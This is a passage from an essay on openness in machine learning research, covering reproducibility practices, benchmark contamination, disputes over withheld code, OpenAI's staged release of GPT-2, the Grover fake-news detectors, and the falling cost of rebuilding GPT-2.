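These limits all address volume and poor quality. A new author with a careful, original paper on cloning voices would need an endorser, and an established author would not need even that. Neither would have to explain who might misuse the method. The rules may even help a scammer slightly, by removing some of the poor papers that make working methods harder to find.

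arXiv has nevertheless built some of the machinery that a check for hazards would need. It can hold a paper for closer inspection, ask a section chair to confirm a moderator's judgement, and hear an appeal. But moderators can recognise an invented reference far more easily than they can judge whether a new technique would help criminals, and they already have too much to read. A hazard rule would also meet opposition from people who dislike the present limits. Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, accepts that arXiv is under heavy pressure but objects that the time of volunteer moderators now determines how much science enters the record each month. A check for hazards would take more of that time, and it would sometimes turn away work that everyone agreed was sound. The authors could then post the paper on their own web pages, as computer scientists did before they took to arXiv.

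## Why are researchers expected to share code, data and benchmarks?

Machine learning researchers expect one another to share code, data and benchmarks mainly because they think sharing speeds up the field and exposes mistakes. Someone reading a preprint has no referee's assurance that its results are right. But the reader can rerun the experiment if the code and data are shared, and can compare the method's score with others if it was tested on a common benchmark.

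### How a benchmark works

Suppose researchers organise a speech recognition contest. They collect recordings and pay people to transcribe them. They publish most of the recordings with their transcripts, so that anyone can train a model on them, and hold back the rest as a test set. Each team submits its model, and a referee runs it on the test recordings, counts the errors and posts the score on a public leaderboard. The test transcripts stay secret because a model trained on them could memorise them and score well without being able to transcribe new speech accurately.

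The linguist Mark Liberman traces this arrangement to a collapse in funding. In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs reviewed research on machine translation, judged the field prone to "glamor and deceit", and nearly ended American work on it for decades. In the late 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted scored contests for translation and hired NIST, the government's standards institute, to keep the test data and act as referee. Funders could then see whether a method worked without trusting the researchers or following their theories. In Liberman's experience, error rates in such contests fall by a steady percentage each year, mostly through small improvements.

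In 1987 David Aha and other students at the University of California, Irvine, started a public archive of datasets, now the UCI Machine Learning Repository, so that researchers could compare methods on the same data. Nobody scored the results independently. Researchers downloaded the answers along with the data, chose their own test portion and reported their own scores, so they could keep adjusting a method until it did well on the test. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, introduced independent scoring through an annual contest that began in 2010. Teams had to name the objects in pictures whose labels the organisers kept secret. A neural network called AlexNet won in 2012, and much of the field soon turned to similar methods.

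### Donoho's explanation of the field's speed

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician Donoho (2023) thinks that neural networks get too much credit for the progress that followed AlexNet. He credits three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and holding contests with a single score. When all three are easy to get online, a researcher can repeat another group's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a better score, which others then try to beat. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". He believes that if AlexNet had never entered the ImageNet contest, some other method would have improved in much the same way.

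He argues that all three practices matter by considering what happens when one is missing. In clinical research, patient data are often private, so groups lack a common dataset. In the Netflix Challenge, a million-dollar contest, the teams did not widely share their code, so others could not build on it. If researchers share data and code but have no contest, anyone can repeat their analysis, but there is no score to attract competitors to the same problem.

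Donoho supports this with historical cases and nearly fifty years of his own experience, but he does not measure how much each practice contributed. Money is the obvious rival explanation. He reports that the world's computing power has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since the smartphone era began, and that companies spent billions on salaries and computation for neural networks. One of his own examples suggests that sharing is not enough. CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, has followed all three practices since 1994 and for most of that time brought gradual progress. Performance jumped when Google's laboratory DeepMind entered with what Donoho calls "overwhelming computational resources". The contest gave DeepMind a well-defined problem and a way to prove its progress, but few other entrants could have afforded the same attempt.

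Donoho wrote partly to rebut fears of an AI catastrophe. He thinks the steady flow of advances comes from sharing, but that outsiders see it and imagine company laboratories are hiding some mysterious power. His argument is also relevant to misuse. He describes how Seurat, a software package for studying gene activity in single cells, took over its field. At one meeting his collaborator wondered whether to trust it, and a few meetings later he was told that nobody would take their work seriously without it. Donoho concluded that Seurat had spread instead of competing tools because it was the easiest to rerun and apply to new data. A voice cloner that was equally easy to use could spread just as fast, including to people with no interest in research.

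### The demand for code

Researchers shared data well before most of them shared code. In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set his group the goal of letting anyone reproduce its results from the software on a CD-ROM. He recalled that some colleagues thought the group were "braggarts, liars, or crazy". Machine learning had its own campaign by 2006, when a workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS) discussed open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

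A later position paper, *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* (Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues, 2007), complained that the field had invented many powerful algorithms but that researchers did not openly share their implementations. Existing software was hard to use and combine. The paper's sixteen authors included Yann LeCun and Bernhard Schölkopf. They wanted better incentives rather than compulsion, and suggested that a journal review software and publish it with short articles. JMLR, the free journal, created such a track the same year. *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), a blog post by someone who had helped to plan the track, explains that resources follow academic recognition, so programmers needed something that others could cite.

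This rewarded researchers for releasing useful tools, but it did less to help readers tell whether a paper's results could be reproduced.

### Results that depend on luck

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how serious this could be in reinforcement learning, a popular area in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers often compare methods on simulated bodies, such as Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in each training run.

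The group ran a standard algorithm, TRPO, on Half-Cheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The averages differed so much that a statistical test gave p = 0.0016, which researchers would normally take as strong evidence of two different methods. An author could therefore claim an improvement that was only luck. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own. Some authors had also run many trials and reported only the best.

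Scores also depended on which implementation of an algorithm researchers used. With the same settings, TRPO scored an average of 1,939 on Half-Cheetah using its inventors' original code, 834 using another group's version and 205 using OpenAI's. A team could therefore claim that its new method was a large advance over OpenAI's version, when the advance would disappear against the original. Even an accurate score could mislead, because a simulated creature in a swimming task could earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing.

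Henderson and colleagues concluded that authors should publish their implementations, all their settings and their evaluation methods. That would settle disputes over which version of TRPO someone had used, but it would not remove the effect of luck, because a reader who reruns the code with the original seeds may get the same lucky result. Authors also have to run more trials and report how much the results vary. The experiments covered four algorithms on a handful of simulated tasks, so they don't show that results elsewhere in machine learning are as unstable.

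### The NeurIPS programme of 2019

Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, helped lead the response at NeurIPS. The organisers' report, *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020), cites an attempt to replicate the results of 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and only 4% when they did not reply. The gap may overstate the value of help, since authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to reply. But it suggests that many papers left out information that other researchers needed to replicate the results.

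In 2019, NeurIPS started requiring authors to complete a checklist about their methods and statistics, asking them to provide code, and inviting outsiders to try to reproduce accepted papers. It expected, but did not require, code with accepted papers that presented experiments on a new algorithm. Authors could provide the code as late as the deadline for the final version, months after reviewers had first seen the paper.

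| Conference | What it asked of authors | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | They could include code | Not reported | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | It strongly encouraged code and considered it in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | It expected code but did not require it | 40% | 74.4% |

Code sharing rose quickly, though the policy may not explain all of the increase, since ICML had reached 67% a few months earlier with different wording. Many authors from companies supplied code only after NeurIPS had accepted their papers. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 reviews, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that they found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases, they had no code and wished they did.

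On the checklist, researchers said they had clearly defined their measures or statistics for 87% of submissions, yet for 36% they said that error bars, which show how much a result varies, did not apply. About a third of reviewers found the answers useful. For the programme's third measure, participants from 73 institutions chose 173 papers to reproduce, often as a student project, and the organisers reviewed 84 reports. They declined to reduce these to a pass rate because most described partial successes and failures in detail. Pineau and colleagues say they had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

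They also list the objections they heard most often to a code policy. Some data are confidential, companies own some of the software, and some experiments need more computing power than any reviewer has. People who reuse code may also copy its mistakes, whereas a reimplementation might reveal them. The list does not include the objection that code could help someone do harm, which seems to have been less common.

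In 2026, NeurIPS still does not require authors to share code if they offer another way to check the result. An author who thinks a program is dangerous can therefore withhold it and let outsiders query a hosted model instead. Colleagues who have learned to distrust papers without code may still question the result.

### Errors that readers cannot see

The best evidence that this distrust is reasonable comes from other sciences that use machine learning. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) studies **data leakage**, which occurs when a model's score is too high because it got information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares leakage to giving students the answers before an exam, and mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had collected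 more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, searched for reviews that had reported leakage. They found 22, which covered 17 fields and identified 294 affected papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. These numbers don't give an error rate, because the list includes only fields where someone had looked and found problems. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviewers had read the papers without checking the code.

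They distinguish eight types of leakage. Some are elementary, such as testing a model on its training data. In others, researchers process the whole dataset before setting the test portion aside, so information from the test data gets into the training data. A model may also use a clue that gives the answer away. For example, one model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it. Or the test may not match the claim, as when researchers include scans of the same patient in both training and test data and then claim that the model works on new patients.

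Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage could matter. Four of the papers claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All four had leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. They needed the code and data to find these errors, because they could not have found any of them by reading the papers.

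The need to check results is a stronger reason to share than convenience. If researchers withhold materials, a false result may go uncorrected for years and other people may act on it, which in medicine could harm patients. The argument is weaker for a voice-cloning paper, since a listener can hear whether the cloned voice sounds right, but a claim that the method outperforms others would still need checking.

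### Two disputes over missing code

In January 2020 a Google Health team reported in *Nature* that its AI system could outperform radiologists at detecting breast cancer in screening images. The team did not release its code, saying the code depended too heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. *Nature* journals normally expect authors to give readers access to code and data.

That October the journal published a protest by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They accepted that the study showed the promise of AI for screening but argued that the missing code and details of its methods undermined its scientific value. Pineau was among the signatories. Haibe-Kains said in a press release from UHN, his hospital network in Toronto, that scientists have to be able to scrutinise a study and reproduce its main finding to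 learn from it (*Scientists voice concerns call for transparency and reproducibility in AI research*).

McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) responded for the Google team in the same issue with *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They argued that widely releasing medical data changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients, so hospitals and other institutions must be careful. They noted that large sets of breast images linked to patients' outcomes are rarely public. They also published further details of their methods, but not the full code.

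Their argument about privacy is a good reason to withhold the images but a weaker one to withhold the training code, which need not contain any patient's records. Other hospitals could have used the code to train a similar system on their own images, and outsiders could have checked it for some kinds of leakage. Neither could have reproduced the published figures without the original data, so releasing the code would have met only part of the critics' demand.

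The second dispute concerned AlphaFold 3, a system from DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 without the working code. Readers got an outline of the algorithm and a website that ran a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial use. DeepMind had released the code of the previous version, and many biologists had built their work on it. A group of them objected in an open letter to *Nature* that they could not properly test the new system or build on it.

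DeepMind replied that it wanted scientists to benefit from AlphaFold 3 but also wanted to protect Isomorphic's business of finding new drugs. Days after the paper was published, it promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but academics had to apply for the weights.

The protesters got more from DeepMind than Haibe-Kains and his colleagues got from Google. One likely reason is that DeepMind could release AlphaFold 3 without exposing anyone's medical records. It also kept control of commercial use, which it had most wanted to protect. The result was a form of restricted access, which some people also propose for hazardous models, though DeepMind adopted it mainly for business reasons.

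### Keeping the answers secret

Researchers object when a company withholds its code, but they accept that benchmark organisers may withhold the test answers. Withholding answers has become more important because companies train language models on large amounts of internet text. Once someone posts a test online, a model may learn the answers in training, even if its developers did not intend to cheat.

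SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in software projects, using automatic tests to check the code they write. Developers used it widely to compare their models, but the faults and their solutions were public. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit, reported by The Decoder, which found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. A model with a high score might be reproducing a programmer's existing solution.

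The audit also found faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems) had such tests. That is roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark. Because OpenAI selected these problems for their difficulty, the same proportion may not hold for the rest. In September Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

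The two faults call for opposite remedies. Secrecy would have kept the solutions out of training data, but outsiders could find the faulty tests only because they could read them. If the organisers had kept everything private, users would have depended on them to notice and admit their own mistakes. As a compromise, NeurIPS requires authors to publish a new dataset but lets them keep an additional test set private. Outsiders can then inspect examples of the questions, though they still have to trust the organisers about the hidden ones.

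A private test set does researchers little harm, because anyone can enter the contest and no entrant sees the answers, whereas hidden code or weights give one group an advantage. Private test sets could also make some hazardous work easier to check. The voice-cloning group could send its model to a trusted referee, who would run it on secret recordings and publish the score without releasing the weights. Other researchers would then have good reason to believe the score but, as with a hosted model, would not learn why the model had done well. Donoho warns that when a contest is close, the winning method may be no more than a set of random adjustments that happened to work.

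## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

In 2019, the year NeurIPS began asking authors for their code, OpenAI announced that it would keep its trained GPT-2 model private because people might misuse it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) reported that this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that it was trained on 8 million web pages, found by following links that users of the forum Reddit had posted and others had approved. Its weights were 1.5 billion numbers, called parameters. Its design was close to that of OpenAI's previous model, GPT, but it was more than ten times as large.

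The larger model was much better at using what came earlier in a text. The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can predict the next word of a long passage. The best earlier model was about as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among 99 equally likely words. GPT-2 reduced this to between eight and nine without training on the benchmark's examples. People manage one or two. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued in the style of a news report. But it usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

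OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It published a paper, a much smaller version of the model and code for generating text, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news, spam, phishing messages and abusive posts on a large scale, or to impersonate others online. A *Wired* headline, quoted in a blog post that Zeus News carried, called the program "too dangerous to make public", a stronger claim than any in OpenAI's post. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what should happen next.

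### Nine months, four versions

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes as a change of position. It also began sharing the larger versions privately with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the new public version | OpenAI's assessment at the time |
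|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The full model might produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | People had found good uses, and OpenAI had found no malicious ones |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's |

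OpenAI's partners studied dangers that had until then been speculative. Researchers at Cornell University showed people news articles that GPT-2 wrote and a person selected. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. When the Cornell team later compared versions of GPT-2, the three largest received average credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more willing to release the full model. Another team, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism.

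When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", Synced (2019) reported. It had come across discussions of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code, instructions or actual cases, and it admitted that it could not know of every threat. Its evidence came from the previous nine months, when the public had only the smaller versions and whatever copies other groups had made. The finding therefore cannot show that the full model was harmless, or that withholding it had prevented any harm.

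### The objections

Some researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who directed machine learning research at the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that "we're still very far away from the risks" and that it was too early to withhold any research. Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, examined the samples in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. In the unicorn story, he noticed that the animals were named for their single horn but had four horns a sentence later. He also suspected that the story's absurd opening made later nonsense harder to spot. He thought none of the samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly.

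Sam Bowman of New York University, who had commented on a draft of OpenAI's announcement, called the decision a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed researchers down without making anyone safer in the long run. Anandkumar agreed, saying in a panel discussion reported by VentureBeat that OpenAI was hurting students and academics with the fewest resources, while malicious groups could still rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published.

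This objection is somewhat at odds with itself, because if anyone can easily rebuild a model, withholding it shouldn't slow researchers for long either. The objection works if most of the people who can afford to rebuild the model don't need it for research. A government running a disinformation campaign could pay for the computation far more easily than a student.

The third complaint was that OpenAI had gone to the press first. It had briefed selected journalists by email before the announcement, on condition that they publish nothing until an agreed time. The Next Web considered this normal, but OpenAI had also let reporters try the model. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that journalists got a demonstration of the full GPT-2, while researchers working on defences were at first shown only a weaker version.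 This complaint is more serious than the one about the email, because reporters could test claims that specialists had to take on trust. Specialists could, however, examine the hundreds of unselected samples that OpenAI published.

François Chollet, who created the machine learning library Keras, was among those who called OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 a publicity stunt. Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, took this charge seriously. In *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, he noted that OpenAI had sought press coverage and that, as a nonprofit, it could probably turn attention into donations. He trusted its motives because he knew many of the people involved, but conceded that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for them. He thought its questions about misuse deserved an answer even if it had acted out of greed. He was right that a laboratory's motives don't determine whether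 its model is dangerous, but they do affect how far others should trust its judgement when they cannot test the model themselves.

### The defence

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research group fast.ai, told Axios that OpenAI "did the right thing", even if it had explained itself poorly. But in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, he said he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. He compared a sudden release to a zero-day attack, in which someone exploits a software flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. Withholding the model would give people perhaps a couple of months to get ready. But it would also leave them with fewer defences, and the attackers he feared most were foreign powers that could easily pay for a model of their own.

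Lowe was also unsure whether GPT-2 deserved so much caution, but he defended the effort to set norms before a more dangerous model appeared. He wanted researchers to discuss those norms openly, perhaps at a conference workshop, and suggested a safety checklist like the reproducibility checklist that conferences were adopting. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University supported OpenAI more firmly, calling its decision "amazingly responsible".

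The fullest debate took place in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Zhang divided dangerous technologies into two kinds. Destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, do the same damage whether or not people know about them, so societies have to restrict access. Deceptive ones lose much of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin's officials could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let anyone alter photographs, and society coped by becoming more sceptical. Zhang concluded that OpenAI should release GPT-2, though he would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

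Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* that the main danger was astroturfing, the faking of public support. A company or government could use GPT-2 to post thousands of varied comments, each too short to reveal the model's weaknesses. Public awareness would not be enough, because online discussion depends on people assuming that they are reading one another's words. Websites could verify every user's identity, but that would end anonymity, and users who listened only to people they already trusted would become more isolated from other views.

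Zelikman had the better argument about this kind of misuse. People who know that Photoshop exists can doubt a particular photograph, but knowing that some comments are fake doesn't help them tell which ones, and may lead them to distrust genuine people. Zhang's point about awareness also gives only limited support for releasing the weights, because OpenAI had alarmed the public with a blog post and some samples before anyone outside the company could download the full model.

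Zelikman conceded that someone would probably put a copy of GPT-2 online within months, and that the groups with the most to gain could build their own. He still thought withholding it was worthwhile as practice, because researchers and legislators could use a relatively harmless case to work out rules for harder ones. Meanwhile, he would have let some nonprofit institutions use it for specific research under contract.

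### Grover and the case for access

Zellers and his colleagues thought that keeping such models private would make people less safe, because defenders needed them too. They built their own model, Grover, which used GPT-2's design and, in its largest version, had the same number of parameters. They trained it on news articles, and it writes an article to match a given website, date and headline.

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) first measured how convincing articles by the language model Grover were. Paid raters rated human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness on average, and Grover's versions of the same articles 2.42. For ordinary news, the raters preferred the work of human journalists.

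The researchers then trained Grover and several other programs to detect Grover's writing, using 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people. They tested the programs on 8,000 more articles, where random guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy against the 1.5-billion Grover | Accuracy against the 355-million Grover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 98.7% |
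| Grover, middle | 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 77.2% |
| BERT, from Google | 340 million | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| FastText, a much simpler program | 11 million | 63.8% | 65.4% |

Zellers and colleagues summarised the result as 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best existing detectors, though the 73% is slightly higher than the detailed figures for those detectors. They concluded that the best defence against Grover was Grover itself. Size explains much of the gap, because the largest Grover had four times as many parameters as any rival. The middle-sized Grover led the similar-sized GPT-2 by only about nine points.

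These figures give some support to both sides. The middle-sized Grover missed far more of the largest version's articles than the largest version itself did, so defenders who have only a smaller public model are at a disadvantage. But an attacker who secretly trained a model larger than any public one would have the same advantage over everybody. Detectors trained on only a few articles from the largest Grover did no better than guessing, but adding articles from the middle-sized version raised their accuracy to about 78%. This suggests that staged release can help defenders prepare for a model they don't yet have.

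It is less clear that they need the weights. In May 2019 OpenAI published about 250,000 samples of text from each version of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding, and anyone could train a detector on them. OpenAI built its own detector from RoBERTa, a different and much smaller language model, and reported that it caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's text. This shows that a detector can work well without being built from the model it is meant to catch. It doesn't show that OpenAI's detector was better than Grover, because the two were tested on different kinds of writing. The weights would still let someone building a detector generate new samples in any way an attacker might, and OpenAI found that a detector's accuracy depended heavily on how the samples had been generated.

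Even a good detector may offer little defence. In its August report, OpenAI estimated that a detector in everyday use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. Suppose a website carries a million articles, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector with 92% accuracy on both kinds would catch 9,200 of the machine-written articles but wrongly flag 79,200 written by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag 990.

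Attackers can also adapt by training the model further on their own material, changing how it chooses words, or generating many articles and posting only those that a detector doesn't flag. Releasing a detector makes this last method easier, as OpenAI acknowledged when it released one. Zellers and colleagues found that certain settings made Grover's articles hardest to detect, and warned that articles from models built differently might evade detection altogether.

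A detector also has to be used before it can protect anyone. Zellers and colleagues wanted platforms to scan news articles as YouTube scans videos for pornography, with people checking the results in case the software flagged real news. OpenAI thought platforms would also need to examine more than the text, and that the public would need educating. Giving researchers a model won't achieve any of this unless the platforms cooperate.

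Zellers' team published Grover's code and smaller versions, but it too restricted the largest. Researchers had to apply for it, and more than 30 teams had received it when Zellers wrote his essay. He admitted that checking every applicant took a lot of time and that his team had made up the rules by itself. He suggested that reviewers on a site such as OpenReview or arXiv might vote on whether to release a model's weights. He defended releasing Grover partly because it could not yet write news as well as people could, and anyone using it for propaganda would have to guide it closely. Someone who favored restraint could accept that argument and still want to withhold a stronger model.

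### What each side could later claim

The critics could point out that OpenAI had found no misuse and had released the whole model within nine months. Other groups had rebuilt GPT-2 in the meantime. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had made one of these copies, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, where some of Grover's creators worked, praised OpenAI's attempt at a careful process but doubted that it had needed so much fanfare.

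Defenders of the staged release could point to the partners' studies and to the discussion that OpenAI had started. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, had wanted to set one, saying that the field would one day need past examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

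*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) built on the precedent by recommending that outsiders audit a model during its staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access. If the developer decides, auditors may fear losing access for reporting something unflattering. Such a board would also have answered part of the complaint about journalists, since OpenAI could not have decided alone who tested its claims.

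GPT-2 is trivial by today's standards. *Scaling hypothesis* notes that OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which was 117 times larger, in May 2020. Critics can reasonably say that people who were alarmed by GPT-2 misjudged it. But such rapid growth also supports Zelikman's case for practising early, because a far more capable model arrived little more than a year after the first argument.

Zhang had feared that machine learning would start to become less open in 2019. Giansiracusa observed in *In the Name of Openness* (2022) that OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and that Facebook released an open alternative two years later. By the time of GPT-4, OpenAI was citing competition as well as safety as reasons for withholding technical details.

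## Does withholding work when published results are cheap to rebuild?

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two graduate students at Brown University posted their own copy. Many opponents of restraint conclude from cases like this that withholding a model achieves nothing if a paper tells people how to rebuild it and rebuilding it is cheap. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that limits on the technology would fail "because people will just go around that". Whether this is right depends on how hard it is to turn a paper into a working model, and on who can do it.

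### What a deep learning framework does

Rebuilding published results became much easier once researchers no longer had to write all the code themselves. A **deep learning framework** is a library of ready-made code for building and training neural networks. Its most valuable function is to calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. Training uses this information to adjust the weights and reduce the error.

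Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and multiplies its input, x, by w. If x is 2, w is 3 and the correct output is 10, the model outputs 6 and its squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2x(wx − 10), or −16. The slope is negative, so raising w will reduce the error. If the program raises w by a tenth of 16, to 4.6, the model outputs 9.2 and the squared error falls to 0.64.

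A real model may have billions of weights, arranged in layers that feed into one another. Researchers used to work out the slopes by hand and write separate code for them, and a mistake could spoil the training without causing an obvious error. Frameworks use **automatic differentiation**, which records every operation the model performs, then works backwards through the record, using the chain rule from calculus to find the slope for each weight. They also supply standard layers that a researcher can add in about a line of code. Researchers don't have to program graphics processors directly, because the frameworks run the arithmetic on those chips, which do thousands of calculations at once.

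Several groups developed these tools in the open. Researchers in Switzerland released Torch in 2002 with ready-made layers, though its later versions used Lua, a language few scientists knew. Theano, from the University of Montreal, let people write a formula in Python and generated the slopes and the graphics processor code from it. Caffe, from Berkeley, became popular for image recognition in the mid-2010s, and its users shared trained models in a "Model Zoo". Google released TensorFlow in 2015. Facebook released PyTorch in 2017, and because it ran like ordinary Python, experiments were easier to write and debug. Developers also built libraries of whole models on top of these frameworks. The best known, Hugging Face's Transformers, lets a user download a published language model and run it with a few lines of code.

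If a paper describes a model made of standard parts, a reader with PyTorch can write most of the network in an afternoon. Withholding the code therefore hides much less than it would have in 2005.

### From a paper to a working model

In a four-hour video lecture in June 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, showed the whole process of reproducing the smallest GPT-2, starting from an empty file. According to his summary, which TechPostsFromX (2024) reposted, he first built the network and made it train quickly. He then took the training settings from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 papers, added tests of the model's performance, and left it to train overnight.

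The Brown students had a harder task in 2019, because they wanted the full model and OpenAI had not released its dataset. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they collected web pages linked from Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, as OpenAI had, and removed Wikipedia, pages not in English, near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned its data, and the GPT-2 researchers did not reply when they wrote to ask, so they could not tell whether their choices matched. They adapted the code that Zellers' team had released for training Grover and kept nearly all its settings, which spared them much of the tuning. They then published their dataset, so later copiers did not have to collect their own. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset still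 had close to 500,000 downloads a month.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had tried first. He told Shevlane that he spent about 200 hours on his copy, that he had never used this type of model before, and that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". His model was still much worse than the full GPT-2. Zellers thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some important training settings. Papers often leave out this kind of know-how, so a beginner can follow the description, get a program that runs, and still not know why its results are poor.

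Training with less computation also lowers a model's quality. In *How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)*, bkkaggle (2020) trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 for about an eighth as many steps as OpenAI had. The copy's uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to a choice among about 21 equally likely words, compared with 17 for the original.

### The falling price of GPT-2

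In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the training run for the full GPT-2, based on 32 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. He has since trained models of similar ability on eight H100s, Nvidia chips that anyone can rent by the hour. Morales reported the first of these runs in *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, and Karpathy (2025), on the page where he keeps the code and a table of records, give figures for later runs.

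| Date | Who trained the model | Hardware | Time | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Brown students | Google cloud computers | Not reported | $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Karpathy | 8 H100s | 24 hours | $672 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy | 8 H100s | 12 hours | $288 |
| January 2026 | Karpathy | 8 H100s | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | Karpathy and a contributor | 8 H100s | 2.02 hours | $48 |

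The price fell by a factor of about 900 in seven years. Faster chips explain part of the drop, and better software and data explain much of the rest. In March 2026, for example, switching to a dataset from Nvidia helped cut training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy's target is to beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. A model with a different design can do this, and the 2025 and 2026 models are not exact copies of GPT-2.

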